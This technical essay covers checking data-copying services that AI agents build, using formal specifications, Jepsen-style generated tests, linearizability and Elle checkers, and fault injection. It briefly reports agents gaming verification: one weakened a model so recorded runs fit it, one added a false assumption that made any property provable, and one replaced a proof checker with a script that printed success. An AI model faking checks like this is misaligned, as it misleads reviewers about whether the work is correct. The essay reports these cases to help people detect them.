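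In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated TLA+ specifications into Verus, a verifier for Rust, to bring proof and code together. Their automatic translator produced 5,160 usable problems, each a specification with one property, and Anthropic's Opus proved 3,094. Opus did worse on rules like the progress rule, proving 304 of 809, according to Demirbas's post on Metadata, also titled *TLA-Verus* (2026). Demirbas objects that the work produces no runnable code and doesn't establish that a translated specification means the same as the original. Demirbas helped write a rival benchmark, but Strelbytska and colleagues concede both points and leave the link to code for later.

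Specula works in the opposite direction, deriving the specification from existing code. Its developers had earlier asked Claude for a specification of etcd. The result looked polished, but it resembled Raft, the published protocol that etcd follows, and had little to do with etcd's own code (SIGOPS, *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*). *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents record what the real program does, step by step, and check that the specification permits each recorded run.

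A model that permits everything passes this check, so an agent can pass it by making the model too permissive. In one case an agent repaired its model of Kudu, a storage system, by letting a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The recorded runs then fitted the model, but in the model a delayed message could erase a committed entry, much as the delayed update restored order 7301. Checking the model against invariants as well exposed the bad repair.

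Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems. The researchers had reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68. Specula doesn't prove that a system is free of bugs, since the recorded runs include only behavior that occurred and the search stops at a time limit. Its agents infer the invariants from code, tests, documents and past bug reports. If none of these sources covers deletes, the inferred invariants for the orders service might not cover them either.

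*GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) comes closest to proving something about a warehouse. Its agents wrote database query engines in Rust together with proofs, which a separate verifier checked against a fixed definition of SQL. The proofs show that every query returns a result that SQL permits, on every valid database. They also show that storage loses nothing, because the same stored data can never represent two different databases. The orders service could apply this second requirement to its copy. A copy that stores a missing delivery date as the text "NULL" would fail, because nobody could tell from the copy whether the source held a missing date or the text "NULL".

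For comparison, Lao and Trummer examined engines from Bespoke OLAP, a similar system that relies on tests, and found wrong answers for 16 of 28 query types. One engine failed on an order with 70 lines because its code allowed at most 64. Most of these failures occurred only on valid data that the researchers had deliberately constructed. GenDB-V's guarantees still depend on its definition of SQL, the verifier, the compiler and the hardware. They cover loading a database and querying it, but not a stream of changes from another system or a crash between two writes.

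### When the code and the specification share a mistake

A proof compares code or a design with a specification, so it cannot catch an error in the specification itself. Suppose the shop asks for "new and changed orders" in the warehouse, and an agent takes this to exclude deletes. The agent writes the rule

*S*(*C*) ⊆ copy

which requires every source order to be in the warehouse, where the shop wanted copy = *S*(*C*). It then writes code that satisfies the rule and proves that it does. The proof is valid, and the warehouse gains 80 leftover rows an hour.

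Verification finds errors when two separate statements of the same intention disagree, and code derived from its own specification almost never disagrees with it. Better models won't remove this problem, according to Metadata's *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026). *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, makes the more basic point that nobody can prove a specification correct.

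At a 2026 conference, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, used the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what their instructions capture. Stoica gave the example of the key-value store that kept no values, and asked whether anyone in the audience would think to specify that such a store must store things. Demirbas replied in the muratbuffalo conference report that this would be among the first things to write down, since a specification exists to state what seems too obvious to mention. One such requirement for the copy is that an order deleted at the source also disappears from the copy. Demirbas is right about the requirements somebody thinks of, but a specification will still miss the ones nobody does.

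In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested PICK, a tool for finding out what people mean by a request. PICK has a model write several candidate formulas for the request, four in the studies. It then finds concrete cases on which the candidates disagree and asks the user to accept or reject each case. PICK drops a candidate after two answers that contradict it. If it drops them all, that warns the user that something is wrong.

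In one study, people had to choose the right pattern for strings of *a* and *b* with *b* in every even position. Of those who saw only the candidate patterns, 22% chose correctly, compared with 60 to 72% of those who used PICK. On a task where every candidate was wrong, the figures were 26% and 66 to 70%. Another study used temporal logic, the kind of logic used in the orders rules. Crowdworkers with no training in it got 56% right, compared with about 44% for trained people who had written formulas for the same problems in earlier studies. That comparison is weaker because the two groups did different tasks.

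PICK can't yet handle the orders service directly, because it works only for languages in which a computer can work out where two formulas differ. That rules out SQL, and Demirbas describes its use on full TLA+ specifications as an open problem. A reviewer can still apply the method by hand. The shop's manager may not be able to judge a formula with ⊆, but can say whether tomorrow's revenue report should include an order that staff deleted today, and whether last year's report should. If the answers differ, the shop needs a current copy and an archive, each with its own rule.

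The reviewer can then test the specification on tiny cases. Suppose the source holds orders 1 and 2 and has deleted order 3. The rule copy = *S*(*C*) accepts only a warehouse with exactly orders 1 and 2. The agent's rule, which uses ⊆, also accepts a warehouse that still has order 3, and the rule for deletes alone accepts an empty warehouse. The test takes a few minutes and would expose the misreading before anyone attempted a proof.

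### What to ask for when someone claims a proof

Orkes advertised a formal proof of ParticleDB but had no specification to show Jepsen. A reviewer who is offered such a proof for the orders service should ask for the specification file, the properties as formulas, the assumptions, and how many orders, changes and crashes the model checker covered. The reviewer also needs to know who wrote the properties and how the specification was compared with the current version of the code.

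The last thing to ask for is whatever is needed to rerun the check on a machine that the agent could not alter. Cheng and colleagues caught one agent adding a false assumption to a specification, which made any property provable. Another agent replaced the proof checker with a three-line script that printed that all 214 proof steps had passed.

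## Generating test workloads and judging the results

Testing the rule copy = *S*(*C*) requires a set of changes to check it on. People usually write a few examples by hand, such as inserting an order, updating it, deleting it, and comparing the tables. But if an order can undergo five kinds of change, there are 15,625 possible sequences of six changes to it. A hand-written suite might contain thirty of them, and the code's author probably considered the same thirty when writing the code.

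According to a talk at Deconstruct, a software conference in Seattle, someone who stored −5, −3, 0, 3 and 5 in the database FaunaDB could read back only 0, 3 and 5, because the database started reading at zero. Its indices could also skip records at the end of a page of results, according to Jepsen's *All Posts*. A test with only five small positive numbers would miss both faults.

Example-based tests also leave timing to chance. *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) describes a fault that had been in SQLite's write-ahead log since 2010. It needed such exact timing that the developers never saw it occur naturally and had to add special code to trigger it when testing the fix.

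### How a generated test runs

A generated test has a program choose the operations, usually in four steps:

1. A generator picks random operations, such as inserts and deletes, using a seed (a number that fixes its random choices).
2. Several clients run the operations at once while the service copies the results. The test records every operation with its start, end and result. This record is the history.
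3. A checker decides whether the history and the final tables obey the rules.
4. If they don't, the test shrinks the failure to a short case that a person can read.

Jepsen follows the first three steps on real programs running on real servers, so the errors it finds can also happen in production, but a run without errors doesn't show that untested operations are correct.

Suppose a run of 2,000 operations leaves one order with an empty note in the warehouse. To shrink the failure, the test drops half of the operations and runs the rest. If the note is still empty, the test continues with the shorter list. Otherwise it tries the other half, then smaller pieces. It might end with two operations: one that inserts an order with a 3,000-character note and one that changes the order's status. The failure then disappears when the test shortens the note to around 2 kilobytes, which suggests the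 cause is the large values that PostgreSQL leaves out of its change events.

Shrinking works badly when a failure depends on timing. If a fault appears in only three runs out of ten, a test that tries each shortened list of operations once will often discard operations that matter. Trying each list ten times raises the chance of seeing the fault to 97%. Jepsen (2025) added fixed seeds to its testing library, which repeat the generator's choices, but server and network timing still varies between runs.

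### A workload for the orders table

The shop's real traffic would make a poor test. Only about 2.6% of its changes are deletes. If a test made 1,000 changes to orders picked at random from 10 million, the chance of any order changing more than once would be about 5%. Stale retries and expired tombstones do harm only when one order changes several times, so the workload should change the same few orders repeatedly and include many deletes.

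| What to generate | A reasonable setting | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Few order numbers | 20 at a time | Old changes that overwrite newer ones |
| Unique values | A new number in the note of every write | Duplicate, stale or invented values |
| Deletes and re-inserts | 30% deletes, half of them followed by a re-insert | Leftover rows, and tombstones that block valid orders |
| Multi-row transactions | 1 to 10 changes, sometimes 1,200 | Transactions split between batches |
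| Missing values | NULL, an empty string or the text "NULL" in a tenth of fields | Code that confuses the three |
| Large rows | 3,000 random characters in a tenth of notes | Notes erased by unrelated updates |
| Schema changes | A new column every few hundred operations | Old rows without the new value |

Unique values let a tester trace each row to the write that produced it. *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020) calls this property recoverability. For example, if a leftover row's note contains "write 412", the tester can look up that write and see which delete should have removed the row. If the test had written "paid" a thousand times, a leftover "paid" row could have come from any of those writes.

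Even if the shop never reuses an order number, staff can restore an order they deleted by mistake. A service that ignores every event for a deleted order would lose the restored one. The rule for deletes must also account for re-inserts: an order must be absent from the copy if the source deleted it at or before the checkpoint and has not inserted it again since. The each-row rule already covers this case.

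The large notes have to be random text because PostgreSQL compresses long values before it decides where to store them. Three thousand copies of the letter "a" shrink to a few dozen bytes and stay in the main row, so the change event includes the note and the test passes.

The workload needs operations that change the schema. If the shop adds a `delivery_type` column with the default "standard", PostgreSQL shows that value for all 10 million existing orders but emits no change events for them. A warehouse that adds the column without the default will show NULL for each old order until somebody edits that order. Jepsen found a related fault in YugabyteDB, where a race condition could set columns with a default to NULL.

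One generator is rarely enough. When TigerBeetle's developers changed how its servers route messages to one another, they wrote four very different generated tests for the routing component (TigerBeetle's *A Tale Of Four Fuzzers*, 2025). They also believed their generated tests covered the query engine well, until Jepsen found an error in it that affected correctness (TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)*, 2025). For the orders service, a workload of 20 busy orders would miss faults that appear only in a large table, so a second workload should copy a few million rows and change them rarely.

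### Four ways to judge the result

| Checker | What it can decide | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| In-memory model | Whether the copy matches some past state of the source | The right answer when several clients write at once |
| Trusted implementation | Whether two programs disagree | Mistakes that both programs make |
| Final comparison of source and copy | Whether any row is missing, left over or wrong at the end | Errors that later changes repaired |
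| History checker | Whether the reads and writes fit a consistency model | Errors that no recorded read reveals |

The model can be as simple as a Python dictionary that maps order numbers to rows. If one client makes 1,000 changes one after another, the test updates the dictionary after each change and keeps all 1,001 versions. At any moment, the warehouse must match one of these versions, and no read may match an earlier version than the previous read did. This checks the past-state rule while the service runs.

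When several clients make overlapping changes, the test has no record of which came first, but the change log does. A program can replay the log to rebuild every past state, as long as it has its own code for reading the log. Otherwise, a mistake in decoding deletes will appear in both the service and the check.

A tester who has a trusted implementation to compare against doesn't need to write a model. The tester can use PostgreSQL's own replication to maintain a copy in a second PostgreSQL database, then compare the warehouse with that copy. This comparison would not detect faults in PostgreSQL's log decoding, such as the data loss that its developers fixed in 2025, because the warehouse and the copy would miss the same changes.

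The final comparison is the easiest to write and the best at finding leftover rows. The test stops all writes, waits until the checkpoint has passed the last change, and compares every row. If it doesn't wait, it reports ordinary delay as data loss.

### One order and one unknown write

In the following history, three clients access order 7301 at the source. Each write inserts or replaces the order and puts unique text in its note.

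| No. | Client | Operation | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Write "n1" | 0–1 | Success |
| 2 | B | Write "n2" | 2–12 | Timeout, outcome unknown |
| 3 | C | Read | 3–4 | "n1" |
| 4 | A | Delete | 5–6 | Success |
| 5 | C | Read | 7–8 | No row |
| 6 | A | Write "n3" | 9–10 | Success |
| 7 | A | Delete | 13–14 | Success |

Client B gave up after ten seconds, but its request may still be in a queue, and the database could apply it after operation 7. The write of "n2" therefore has seven possible outcomes. Either it never took effect, or it took effect directly after one of the six other operations.

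The reads rule out two of these. If "n2" had come directly after operation 1, the first read would have returned "n2". If it had come directly after operation 4, the second read would have found a row. In four of the five remaining cases, the delete in operation 7 leaves no row. In the fifth, "n2" comes after the delete, so its row remains.

Suppose the workload has stopped and the checkpoint has passed operation 7. The copy could then hold any of these:

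| Order 7301 in the copy | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No row | Legal |
| "n2" | Legal if B's write came last, otherwise a lost delete |
| "n1" | Lost delete, because operation 4 removed "n1" and nobody wrote it again |
| "n3" | Lost delete, because operation 7 removed "n3" and nobody wrote it again |
| An empty note | A different error, because no client wrote one |

A late retry that restored the row after the delete would also leave "n1" or "n3", so the tester still has to read the service's log to find the cause. Until the checkpoint passes operation 7, either value may be an old state that the copy is about to move past.

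The clients' history isn't enough to decide the case of "n2", so the tester also checks the source. The tester ends client B's database session so that its write can no longer arrive, waits for the copy to catch up again, and reads the order from both the source and the copy. If the source has no row for the order, a delete removed "n2" and the copy missed that delete.

A test that records the timeout as a failure assumes that the write never happened, so it will raise a false alarm when "n2" legitimately survives. Recording the write as a success at second 12 causes the same false alarm, because the write would then have to come before the delete at second 13.

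### The cost of trying every order

The search for a legal place for "n2" is a small linearizability check. Programs such as Porcupine and Knossos, Jepsen's main linearizability checker, do this for whole histories. They pick an operation that could have come first, apply it to a model, and compare the model's result with the recorded one. If the results match, the checker continues with the next operation; otherwise it goes back and tries another order. The history passes if the model reproduces every recorded result in at least one order.

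When *c* operations run concurrently, there can be *c*! orders to try, which is 3.6 million for ten operations and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. Checkers skip many of these orders, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Kingsbury and Alvaro stopped each run of Knossos after 100 seconds on a 24-core machine. With 40 or more concurrent clients, Knossos generally could not check even 5,000-transaction histories within that limit.

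Timeouts make the search harder because an operation with an unknown outcome overlaps everything after it. Twenty timed-out writes allow over a million combinations of which ones took effect, even before the checker considers their order. Testers therefore keep histories short and check each row separately. Checking rows separately is valid because a system is linearizable exactly when each of its objects is.

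In the shop's pipeline, linearizability checking suits the source database or the store that holds the checkpoint, but not the warehouse, which lags by design.

### How Elle finds contradictions

Elle, the checker that Kingsbury and Alvaro built, infers from the recorded results which transactions must have come before others and looks for a contradiction, instead of searching for a valid order.

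The method depends on the data that the test writes. Each object is a list, and each write appends a unique number to one of these lists. A read of [2, 1, 5, 4] shows that the database applied those four appends in that order. In an SQL database, the test can store each list as comma-separated numbers in a text column.

From such reads, Elle infers three kinds of dependency between two transactions:

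- Write-write: the second appended directly after the first one's value.
- Write-read: the second read a value that the first had appended.
- Read-write: the first read the list before the second one's append.

In each case, the first transaction must come before the second. Elle draws the dependencies as arrows between transactions and searches for a cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its start. Kingsbury and Alvaro found one in TiDB, with three transactions on list 34:

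- *T*₁ read [2, 1] and then appended 4.
- *T*₂ appended 5.
- *T*₃ later read [2, 1, 5, 4].

*T*₁ read the list without the 5 that *T*₂ appended, so *T*₁ came before *T*₂. But the final list has *T*₁'s 4 after the 5, so *T*₁ also came after *T*₂. These two dependencies form a cycle, and no order of the transactions fits both. TiDB was supposed to provide snapshot isolation, which forbids this cycle, but its automatic retries caused it. Elle reports the shortest cycle it finds with an explanation much like this one, so a person can check the result by hand.

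Elle's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the history, and concurrency has little effect on it. It checked hundreds of thousands of transactions in tens of seconds and found anomalies in all four databases in the study. Kingsbury and Alvaro proved that their method is sound, so any anomaly it reports must be real if the test recorded the results correctly. Elle can still miss real anomalies, because some writes are never read and some outcomes stay unknown.

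Elle is less helpful with deletes. Its model assumes that an object never returns to an earlier version, but a deleted order becomes absent again. It also handles only reads of individual objects, while a revenue report asks for every order that meets a condition, such as all orders from October. A leftover row can make the result of that kind of query wrong. In a conference talk it announced in March 2026, Jepsen still treated checking such queries as an open question. A team can use Elle to test whether the warehouse handles concurrent transactions correctly, but needs a model or a final comparison to find lost deletes.

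### What it took to test Antietcd

Vitastor is a storage system with its own small replacement for etcd, called Antietcd. Vitastor's *Small, but with transaction isolation* (2026) describes how the system's developer wrote Jepsen tests for Antietcd over the New Year holidays. The tests are about 1,500 lines long, and Antietcd itself is about 3,000. The developer had never used Clojure, the language of Jepsen's library, and ran everything on five virtual machines on one computer.

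Most of the early failures came from the tests. Elle reported anomalies because the test client retried writes whose outcome it didn't know, added numbers in the middle of lists, and left some keys out of its reads. A change to the program seemed to have no effect because the test machines were still running a cached old version. A test for change notifications failed because it required every subscriber to receive every change, a guarantee that Antietcd was not designed to provide. The developer rewrote the test to accept gaps as long as each subscriber saw only real past states, in order.

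According to the account, a client should record an operation as failed only if it knows that the database did not apply it.

The first, simpler tests found only minor faults, including a familiar one in which Antietcd returned status 200 when it failed to forward a request. The notification test then found a serious error. If a server crashed before a change reached enough other servers, subscribers could receive a change that the cluster later discarded. The developer fixed this by locking each key until the change was safe, which added about 500 lines.

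The second serious error appeared only under load. Elle's list test passed with 100 parallel clients but reported five kinds of anomaly with 200. One client had written [3] to a list, and another had then replaced it with [19], losing the 3. This happened because Antietcd labelled each response with the database's latest revision number instead of the revision at which it carried out the request. The second client received an empty list labelled revision 47, although revision 47 was the change that added the 3. It then sent a write that would apply only if the list had not changed since revision 47. The list had not, so the database accepted the write.

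A copying service that reads its rows before the log position makes the same mistake. Once the developer fixed the label, the anomalies disappeared.

### A fault in the checker

On 16 October 2026, Jepsen released version 0.3.15 of its library to fix what it called a "major safety bug" in Elle's rw-register workload. This workload tests databases where a write replaces the old value, as an ordinary SQL update does. It gives Elle less information than the list workload does, because a read of "n3" identifies the write that produced that value but not the value it replaced. Two errors in Bifurcan, a data structure library that Elle uses, caused the bug. Bifurcan's developers have since fixed both.

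The release note doesn't specify which earlier versions had the fault, or whether it made Elle miss real errors or report false ones. A person can catch a false report by reading the cycle and seeing that the transactions don't contradict each other, but a clean result contains no cycle to check. Anyone who relies on a clean rw-register result from an older version should therefore run the new version on the saved history, or repeat the test if nobody saved it. Antietcd's developer ran both the rw-register workload and the list workload in January 2026. Antietcd's results probably stand, because the list workload is the stronger of the two and the release note doesn't mention it.

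Jepsen has had to correct its own testing tools. *YugaByte DB 1.1.9*, one of its reports, carries an April 2019 correction about a bug in one of the tests it relied on. Jepsen (2024) fixed a rare bug that could print operations in a history with the wrong data, which would mislead anyone checking a failure by hand.

A reviewer who receives a clean result for the orders service should ask for the saved history and the checker's version number. In a few minutes, the reviewer can also give the checker a history with a known error, such as the seven operations above with "n3" left in the copy, and confirm that it reports the lost delete.

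## Injecting faults

If nothing fails during the test, the orders service can pass every check and still be wrong, because most of the errors described so far need a crash, a refused write or a lost connection to trigger them. Fault injection causes these events on purpose while the workload runs, and the checker then examines the tables as before.

### How many severe failures start in error handling

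The classic evidence for testing this way comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software mishandled an explicit error that need not have been serious. Only 25% of the other 150 failures involved faulty error handling.

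In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty, only logged the error, shut down the whole cluster on too broad a class of errors, or contained a comment such as "TODO". In another 23%, any test that ran the handler once would have exposed the fault. HBase lost data while splitting a table that had grown too large. The split failed after HBase had removed the old part's record but before it had created the new ones, and the handler logged the error and carried on.

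Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each error handler and working out a test that reaches it, because random faults may never produce the rare chain of events that triggers some handlers. For the orders service, this means listing every `except` and writing a test for each. A laptop is usually enough to run these tests, since 98% of the 198 failures needed three machines or fewer and a unit test could reproduce 77%.

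The sample contains only failures that somebody noticed, reported and rated as severe, so the 92% is weak evidence of how often bad error handling silently corrupts data.

### Seven faults for the orders service

Injecting several of these faults requires a proxy, a small program between the service and the warehouse that forwards requests and can drop, delay or change them. A proxy works even if another company hosts the warehouse, so that nobody at the shop can crash it.

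| Fault | Failure it can expose | How to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill between two steps | Changes skipped or applied twice after the restart | End the process just before each outside call in turn |
| Bulk write accepted in part | Partial batch | The proxy removes 20 of 500 changes and lists them as refused in a reply with status 200 |
| Timeout after success | Duplicate rows, or a service that misreads its own checkpoint | The proxy forwards the write and discards the reply |
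| Network split | An old copy of the service that overwrites newer rows | Firewall rules block some connections and leave others open |
| Lost disk writes | A checkpoint that survives while the rows before it do not | Cut the power to a virtual machine, or use a file system that drops unsynced writes |
| Discarded log segment | A gap that the service passes over in silence | Stop the service, delete orders, make PostgreSQL discard the log, restart |
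| Restart with a new version | New code that misreads an old checkpoint | Kill the old version in mid-batch, start the new one, then go back |

The result of a network-split test depends on which connections the tester cuts. Suppose a supervisor program loses contact with the service and starts a second copy, while the first copy still holds 500 changes in memory and keeps trying to write them. To reproduce this, the tester cuts the first copy off from the supervisor and PostgreSQL but leaves its connection to the warehouse open. Cutting every connection would hide the error, because the first copy could no longer write anything. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that NetEm, a network emulator, can also add delay, loss and duplication to real traffic.

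To simulate a discarded log segment, the tester can repeat the earlier test with orders A, B and C and drop the slot. Alternatively, the tester can keep the slot, set `max_slot_wal_keep_size` to a small value and write more log than that while the service is stopped. PostgreSQL removes old log during periodic clean-up, which `CHECKPOINT` triggers immediately.

### Killing the service before every write

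A crash loses data when it falls between saving the checkpoint and writing the rows. A test can try every such moment:

```python
n = 1
while True:
    reset_databases()
    finished = run_service(kill_before_call=n)   # False if the kill happened
    run_service()                                # the restart
    assert rows(warehouse) == rows(source), f"killed before call {n}"
    if finished:
        break
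    n += 1
```

Suppose the test copies two batches, and for each batch the service writes the rows, saves the checkpoint and acknowledges the log position to PostgreSQL. That makes six outside calls, so the loop needs seven runs, the last without a kill. If the agent's code saved the checkpoint before the rows, the second run would lose 500 changes every time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends that testers write down what recovery should achieve before they inject a kill, and that they time the kill to fall within the interval the design is supposed to protect.

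In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) ran this kind of test on 9,100 pieces of code that ten language models wrote for 24 everyday backend tasks. Their harness crashed each program just before its database, file and email calls, reran it as an operator would, and inspected the result. It did this in two modes of Python's `sqlite3` library. In the default mode, the library automatically opens a transaction before the first write, so a crash undoes any uncommitted database changes. In autocommit mode, the database saves each statement's changes immediately.

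Of the working database code that never left data half-updated in the default mode, 54% did so in autocommit mode. After a crash and a second run, one function refunded a customer correctly in the default mode but issued the refund twice in autocommit mode. The fault is hard to see in review. About 12% of the working database code used a `with conn:` block, which looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode.

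The share of working code that recovered perfectly in both modes ranged from 2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5. Asking for crash safety in the prompt helped both the six smaller models run locally and the four accessed through an API. Telling the models that the connection was in autocommit mode helped only the API models. These rates depend on the choice of tasks, and the models had one attempt without running any tests. The 54% figure is more robust because it comes from comparing each program with itself.

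The orders service may depend on its database library in the same way. Running the kill loop once in each transaction mode would show whether the agent's code or the library keeps the rows and the checkpoint together.

The loop misses the case where the service dies while a batch request is in transit, and the request arrives after the restarted service has written newer changes. To reproduce this, the proxy holds the request, the test kills and restarts the service, and the proxy releases the request once the new copy has caught up. The version comparison in the `MERGE` statement should reject the late rows.

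### Losing the reply but not the write

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested what happens when a system acts but fails to register that it did. Xu built a runtime that carries out actions for AI agents, such as updating support tickets, and injected crashes and replays. In 200 such cases, the simpler versions of the runtime repeated 117 actions. The full version gave each action a fixed identifier that the target system recognised, and repeated none.

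Xu then switched off the step in which the runtime queries the target after a crash to check whether an action took effect. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. The full version handled about a seventh of the throughput of the least protected one. Xu's target was a small database on the same machine, so the rates will not apply to a data warehouse.

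The orders service can have a similar problem with idempotent writes. If it stops because it cannot determine whether its last checkpoint was saved, the warehouse contains no wrong rows, and a comparison at that moment may pass. The test should therefore also check the progress rule, which requires the checkpoint to move past every change within 15 minutes.

### Writes that vanish after an acknowledgement

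When a program writes to a file, the operating system normally keeps the data in memory and puts it on the disk later, unless the program requests a sync. Cutting the power can reveal a missing sync because it erases that memory. Killing the program leaves the memory intact, so a kill test cannot reveal a missing sync, however often it runs.

In Jepsen's tests of NATS 2.12.1, a messaging system, the cluster lost writes it had already acknowledged when servers lost power together. Replication protects against the loss of one server because others hold the data, but it doesn't help if every server held the data only in memory. Synadia, the company behind NATS, replied that the `sync_interval` setting lets operators choose between speed and durability. It added that people generally treat the interval as the longest period of writes a power failure can lose, though writes that the system merges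 or reorders complicate this.

A queue with this weakness can break the checkpoint rule even when the service's code is correct. Let *C* again be the checkpoint and *W* the position up to which the next system holds every change. The queue confirms everything up to 8,500, so the service saves 8,500 and acknowledges it to PostgreSQL. The power then fails, and the queue comes back with changes only up to 8,000. *W* is now 8,000 while *C* is still 8,500, and PostgreSQL may already have discarded the log in between.

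Testing for this requires cutting power to all the queue's servers at once. LazyFS, a file system made for such tests, holds unsynced writes in memory and drops them on command. With a hosted warehouse, the shop can only read how the vendor defines an acknowledgement.

### Restarting with a new version

Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, upgraded servers during the tests, and three of the five reported server crashes involved upgrades. TigerBeetle's developers had tested single versions thoroughly, but had no generated tests that crossed versions. In one case, version 0.16.26 had changed what a saved state contained. A server that received the state in its old form and then restarted on the new version lacked information that the other servers had. An internal check detected the difference and stopped the server, so clients never saw wrong data.

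The orders service also has saved state, its checkpoint. Suppose version 1 stores the position of the last change it handled, and version 2 stores the next position to read. After an upgrade, version 2 loads 8,500 and reads that change again, which is harmless. After a rollback, version 1 loads 8,501, treats that change as already handled and resumes at 8,502, so change 8,501 is lost. If the meanings were swapped, the upgrade would lose a change and the rollback would repeat one, so the test has to cover both directions.

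### Faults on a real cluster

Jepsen adds faults to the generated tests described earlier. In its tests of TigerBeetle, clients sent operations to a cluster of three to six Linux machines while a separate process, the nemesis, chose a fault, applied it for a while and undid it. After the workload stopped, the clients kept reading until the outcome of every write was clear, so that the checker had fewer unknown results.

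The nemesis killed and paused processes, cut network links, and shifted clocks by milliseconds to hundreds of seconds. Kingsbury also used it to damage data files by flipping single bits, replacing parts of a file with other parts, and restoring old copies of a part to imitate lost writes.

This method runs the real PostgreSQL, driver and operating system, so nobody has to predict how they will behave. The tester chooses when a fault starts but can't control the exact order of events around it. *losing data is harder than i expected* (2025) shows how much the results can depend on the machine. When a database used asynchronous replication, which can lose recent writes if a server fails, the same tests found data loss in 23% of runs on one type of cloud machine and 75% on a laptop. No runs lost data with synchronous replication.

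A single test on the cloud machine would have had a 77% chance of missing the loss. Detecting it with 95% probability would have taken 12 runs there and three on the laptop.

### Running the service in simulated time

Deterministic simulation testing lets the tester control the order of events. *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) explains that a stress test on several machines is hard to replay, so deterministic simulation runs every part of the system in one thread and handles events one at a time. Amazon Web Services and the distributed database FoundationDB pioneered the practice around 2010, according to Antithesis' *Deterministic simulation testing*.

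For the orders service, a simulated run goes like this:

1. The service receives its clock, network, disk and source of random numbers from outside, so that the test can replace each one.
2. The simulator takes a seed and starts the service with a simulated source and warehouse.
3. At each step, random numbers derived from the seed settle what happens next, such as a reply, a crash or an hour's delay.
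4. The simulator checks the invariants as the run proceeds.
5. If one fails, it prints the seed, and anyone can repeat the run exactly.

The simulated warehouse might look like this, where `rng` draws its numbers from the seed:

```python
class SimWarehouse:
    def write_batch(self, changes):
        fault = rng.choice(["none", "refuse some", "lost request", "lost reply"])
        if fault == "lost request":
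            raise Timeout
        refused = set()
        if fault == "refuse some":
            refused = set(rng.sample(range(len(changes)), min(20, len(changes))))
        for i, change in enumerate(changes):
            if i not in refused:
                self.apply(change)
        if fault == "lost reply":
            raise Timeout
        return Response(status=200, refused=refused)
```

The service receives the same exception whether the request or the reply is lost, but the warehouse holds the rows only if the reply was lost. Correct code has to handle both cases. Simulated time also shortens long waits, so a test can run past Kafka's 24-hour limit on tombstones in an instant.

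The drawback of deterministic simulation testing is that the program must be built for it. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) explains that ordinary threads make a run unrepeatable, so the code has to work in a single thread. One company that wrote its software in Go had to modify the language's runtime, which deliberately schedules tasks at random. An alternative is to run unmodified software inside a simulator that controls the machine or the network. Antithesis sells a service that simulates the machine. *PatchyBFT* (2026) used Shadow, a free network simulator, to test replicas that contained patches written by language models. Some failures appeared only with a particular combination of patches and a particular order of messages. Because the simulator repeats runs exactly, the researchers could trace such failures to sets of three patches.

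Simulation cannot show how the real PostgreSQL or the real warehouse behaves. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* describes testing an application together with Kafka, PostgreSQL and Redis in one simulated process as practically impossible, and even Antithesis says that its customers must replace external systems with stand-ins. A stand-in reproduces only the failures its author knows about. If an agent doesn't know that a bulk interface can reject rows while returning status 200, it will write a service that ignores rejected rows and a simulated warehouse that never rejects any.

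| | Real cluster | Deterministic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | The service, databases, operating system and network | The service's code, with stand-ins for most of the rest |
| What the tester controls | When each fault starts and ends | The order of every event |
| Time per run | Usually minutes, in real time | Often seconds, with waits skipped |
| Repeating a failure | Can take many attempts | Exact, until the code changes |
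| Main cost | Machines and waiting | Designing the service for it and keeping the stand-ins faithful |
| What it cannot see | Rare timings that did not happen to occur | Faults in the parts it replaces |

The same seed may produce a different run after a code change, so the team should turn each failing run into a fixed test. Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB's simulator and later at Antithesis, warns in the same article that a simulator can easily seem to test a lot while exploring very little.

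### Datadog's two projects

*Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues at Datadog, gives the fullest account of agents building infrastructure under simulated faults. In the first project, one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, wrote redis-rust, a copy of the in-memory store Redis.

Within hours the agent had a server that compiled and passed its tests but was wrong in many details. The engineers added checks one layer at a time, each in response to an error that the existing layers had missed. They first ran a simple in-memory table beside the server and compared every reply. This caught basic errors but none that depended on timing, so they added deterministic simulation with injected faults. The simulation needed rules to check, so they wrote TLA+ specifications for the parts that keep servers synchronized. They used Kani, a verifier for Rust, to prove within set bounds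 that merging two servers' data worked correctly. Finally, they checked linearizability on one, three and five servers and ran Redis's own compatibility tests.

A second cluster running redis-rust then received the same traffic as a real Redis cluster in Datadog's staging environment. Response times were similar, but redis-rust used eight times as much memory. The agent cut redis-rust's memory use by 87%.

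Several agents, mainly Claude Code and Codex, built the second project, Helix, a streaming system compatible with Kafka. The engineers wrote the rules first and did not let the agents decide what counts as acknowledged or what must survive a crash.

| Layer | What it does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ specifications | State the rules for people and agents | 2 minutes to read |
| Deterministic simulation | Runs the production code under random faults | About 5 seconds |
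| Stateright | Tries every reachable state of a model | 30 to 60 seconds |
| Kani | Proves properties within set bounds | About 60 seconds |
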